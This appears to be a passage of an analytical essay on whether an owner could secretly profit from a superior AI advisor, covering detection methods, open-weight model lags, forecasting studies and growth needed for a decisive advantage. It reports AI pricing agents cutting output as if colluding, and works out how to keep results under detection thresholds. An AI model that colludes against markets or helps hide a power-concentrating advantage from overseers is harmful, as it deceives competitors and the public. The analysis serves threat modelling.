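Suppose a rival wants to know which of 1,000 firms have the same owner. There are 499,500 pairs of firms to compare, and an analyst who spent a working day on each would need about 2,000 years. An AI could compare the records, staff and lawyers of every pair much faster, but it would make mistakes. Suppose one owner has twenty of the firms, which form 190 pairs, and the AI links half of those pairs but also wrongly links 1% of all the others. It would then report about 95 true links and 5,000 false ones, so about 98% of its links would be false.

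The true links would still stand out because they cluster. On average, the AI would link two of the owner's firms to four or five of the same other firms, compared with about 0.1 for two unrelated firms. If the rival kept only pairs that shared at least four of these links, it would have about 130 true pairs and three false ones, and could then add up the results of the whole group.

These figures are invented, and they assume that the AI's mistakes are independent. If it linked all firms that used the same accountant, for example, innocent firms would form clusters too. Even so, the example suggests that premise 3, that nobody adds up the channels, is the most vulnerable to better AI, because the clues are weak and scattered across many documents, and no one has had the time to read them all.

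A rival's AI could also estimate what able people would have achieved without help, by simulating many of them in the owner's position. A more precise baseline would leave the owner fewer extra wins to pass off as talent. But the owner has no unaided results to check such a simulation against. If it made able people win 2 percentage points less often than they really do, an honest firm would appear to have 200 extra wins in 10,000, or 4 standard errors. The chess programs trained to imitate people erred in the same direction.

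### How quickly followers catch up

A rival with equally good advice has much less need to detect the owner's. The best public evidence on how quickly rivals could get such advice comes from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the trained parameters.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch counted an open model as caught up with an older closed one once the closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025,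 was three months.

More recent estimates vary by model and subject. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. On cybersecurity tasks, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

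The lag may be growing again for Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that it could reach nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms and American developers are making their models harder to copy. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of seven months between Chinese and American models since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

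The leaders also overtake one another quickly. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023, but none of the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed on top for 100 days. Epoch AI puts the median time on top at about seven weeks, but cautions that some of these changes were too small to be statistically significant. In July 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' index came from three different companies and were within three points of one another (*Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

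### What the public figures leave out

These comparisons probably understate how far ahead a secret advisor could be. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune more aggressively for public ones. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would become nearly eight months.

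Epoch also points out that leading companies don't always release their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners were already using it for that purpose before the public could. For a while, a small group had a capability that outsiders knew about but couldn't buy.

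Rivals can learn from a public model in ways they couldn't from a hidden one, such as *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers have made great progress this way, though several of them deny it. Rivals can't distil an advisor that answers only its owner. But the owner then has no customers to help pay for the next version, and has to finance it from wins that must look ordinary.

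Stealing the advisor would close the gap much faster than imitating it. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) proves that no superhuman AI can exist if a rational human opponent may read and copy its source code and it cannot predict the human's choices. But the proof requires a superhuman AI never to do worse than that human in any game, and it relies on a single game, the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or let the stakes grow. Ismail says the result fails without access to the code, which an owner hiding the advisor would refuse. A thief would also need enough chips to run the stolen model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it.

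AI that speeds up AI research could widen a private lead. Suppose the owner is four months ahead and the advisor lets the owner's researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the rival's. After a year, the owner has made 18 months of progress at the rival's pace and the rival has made 12, so the lead has grown from four months to ten.

There is some evidence for such a speed-up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The gains were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to the research. Several companies also now use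 similar agents, and a lead grows only if the leader's research speeds up more than everyone else's.

### Strategic judgement that anyone could buy

General test scores don't show whether a rival's AI would give good strategic advice. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested this more directly in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, using 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. All the projects had started after the models' training ended, and the judges made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before anyone knew how much each project would raise.

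The judges read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise the most money. Nineteen language models each made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders. A group of 346 managers split the same set of comparisons. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without AI.

The correlation in the table measures how well a judge's ranking matched the final one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

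| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The lead over the managers is convincing, but the lead over the best investor is less certain. A lead that large over the investor would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and Gemini was the best of nineteen models, chosen after the results were in. Someone with money to invest also needs to find the few projects that held most of the value, since the amounts raised ranged from $10 to $481,926. The managers' combined top five raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's raised only 50%. In a second test with 26 projects and no human judges, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, but the best models mostly stayed near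 the top.

These models were all available to the public, and GPT-5 Mini is a small one. A hidden owner whose advisor was only as good as these would have had no advantage over a competitor with a subscription, as long as the competitor trusted the model. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation to 0.67, so a firm that let its experts correct the model might have done worse than one that didn't.

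A rival also can't assume that a model near the top of a general index will be good at this kind of prediction. Anthropic's Claude models were near the bottom of the nineteen models, despite being among the strongest on most common tests. In most strategic decisions, rivals would also compete in response to the predictions, but no one did that with the Kickstarter projects.

### When every competitor has an AI strategist

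Research on AI-run firms suggests that competition would not necessarily wipe out the profits from good advice, even if equally good advice were available to everyone.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms chose how much to produce. When AI-run firms faced one another, they produced less and prices rose, much as if they had agreed to it. The larger firms drove this, while smaller firms increased their profits by a larger percentage if they didn't cut production. The study suggests the risk of such coordination may fall if a significant fraction of firms don't use AI.

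Results also depend on whose AI the competitors use. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) put pricing agents built on different companies' models into markets of four firms. Two firms using GPT were enough to stop any market from converging, but markets that mixed the other three models converged as reliably as markets where every firm used the same one.

A better strategist can still profit while its competitors are learning. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares language-model agents with standard learning programs, which start by trying many prices and can take 100,000 to 10 million rounds to settle. Some of the agents earned more by undercutting the programs during that period. This advantage depends on the rival learning slowly, so a rival that switched to a language model might end the exploitation without knowing about it.

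Competition among equally capable AIs may also leave good opportunities unused. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* analyses a mathematical model of an industry in which every firm lets an AI choose its business model from a huge catalogue. Each AI has data only on the results of strategies that firms try. Eventually the AIs predict these results almost perfectly and stop experimenting, although better strategies may remain untried. Profits can stay high because a firm may do better in its own part of the market than by copying another firm.

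In that model, a person can restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalogue, but managers who are already making plenty of money have little reason to do so. A hidden advisor that could find business models missing from the catalogue could exploit their complacency. But its owner would have to use the new strategy openly, and rivals whose predictions had been nearly perfect would notice that they were now wrong.

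### A rising baseline

Widespread AI use also changes what observers consider normal. Suppose unaided firms succeed with 40% of their projects, the advisor's owner could succeed with 90%, and observers accept anything up to 10 points above the norm. The owner can then succeed with up to 50% unnoticed. If public AI raises the norm to 60%, that limit rises to 70%, but the owner is still only 10 points ahead. If the norm reaches 85%, observers would accept 95%, so the owner can use the advisor's full ability without being noticed but is only 5 points ahead.

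Let A be what the advisor can achieve, B the baseline, and m the margin above it that observers accept. Then

surviving advantage = the smaller of m and A − B

A rising baseline makes impressive results less suspicious, but it doesn't put the owner further ahead of competitors unless m also rises. If A stays the same, the owner's advantage eventually shrinks.

The margin might well rise while some firms use AI and others don't. Suppose firms' success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and half of all firms then adopt an AI that adds 20 points. The standard deviation across all firms rises to about 11 points, so a firm can lead the average by about 35 points, up from about 15, before it triggers an alarm set at 3.1 standard deviations. The owner can truthfully say that the firm uses AI, like many others, without saying which AI. This transition may be the best time to hide an advisor.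 A rival could shrink the margin again by comparing the owner's firm only with others that use AI.

Public AI also gives rivals a new way to check decisions. They can put the owner's problem to the leading public models a thousand times and see whether any of them proposes the owner's plan. In the Kickstarter tournament, rankings by most versions of GPT-5 agreed closely, so a choice outside their usual range might stand out. Such a choice wouldn't prove much by itself, since people with private information also make choices that no public model would suggest.

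It is becoming harder to measure what people can do without AI. Csaszar and colleagues recruited 368 managers but excluded 22 who appeared to have used AI, pasted in text, typed implausibly fast or failed attention checks. They kept the investors on camera partly for the same reason. A rival who wants a human baseline will increasingly have to rely on old records or supervised tests.

### Defences that need no suspicion

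A firm can harden its defenses without having a baseline or accusing anyone. Suppose it spends $1 million a year to guard its bids and plans more closely, and this prevents $1.5 million a year in losses to ordinary thieves and leaks. The precaution is worthwhile even if there is no hidden advisor. If there is one, the precaution also removes some of its opportunities.

In software security, for example, The Epoch Brief reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Disclosing a flaw doesn't fix it on every computer, but many of these flaws will be useless to an advisor that had found them earlier and kept them for its owner.

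Publishing a security fix can endanger users who have not yet installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the finding that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet installed into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Rivals who install updates slowly may therefore become more vulnerable as AI improves, including to attackers with no secret advisor.

Hardening works best against theft, sabotage and the exploitation of mistakes, and hardly at all against a better product. A drug company can protect its files, but it can't stop patients from preferring a competitor's better drug. It could lobby for rules that keep the drug off the market, though this would harm everyone who needs it.

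Nuclear weapons give states one defence against a decisive strategic advantage. Even a richer and cleverer opponent can't safely conquer a state that can still retaliate with them after any attack. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between an AI advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact and a "strategic monopoly" that overturns it, for example by making hidden submarines visible or stopping every missile. A state that kept its deterrent secure could prevent the monopoly without detecting the advisor or matching its advice, but it would have to anticipate weapons that nobody has invented yet.

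### Slow growth and short leads

An owner who avoids conspicuous wins needs time, and has less of it as rivals improve. Suppose the owner's businesses start at one-hundredth of their rivals' combined size. The table shows how much they grow relative to those rivals during a lead of four or nine months, and how long they would take to match their combined size.

| Growth relative to rivals | Gain in 4 months | Gain in 9 months | Time to grow 100-fold |
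|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 9% | 22% | 17.5 years |
| Doubling every year | 26% | 68% | 6.6 years |
| Tripling every year | 44% | 128% | 4.2 years |

Tripling every year would stand out in almost any established industry. Even growth of 30% a year might not stay hidden for long. In the earlier example, where annual returns had a standard deviation of 15 points due to luck, a fund that beat good funds by 30 points a year would have an even chance of setting off the alarm within about two and a half years. It would need seven times as long to grow 100-fold.

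The owner could try to keep the lead by improving the advisor as fast as rivals improve their AI. A four-month lead could then last for decades, but the owner's advice would only ever be better by what four months of progress adds. Nobody has measured whether that is enough for 30% faster growth. Staying ahead for 17.5 years would also be very different from anything in the public record so far. At one new leader every seven weeks, first place would change hands about 130 times in that time.

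Slow growth therefore looks promising only if the private lead is much larger than the public ones, or if it widens because the advisor speeds up its own development. An owner who could turn a lead into a decisive advantage in one quick step wouldn't need decades of hidden profits. A lead of a few months might be enough, as in Bostrom's six-month example. The advisor would then have to stay hidden only until that step, and rivals' best protection would be whatever systems they had already secured.
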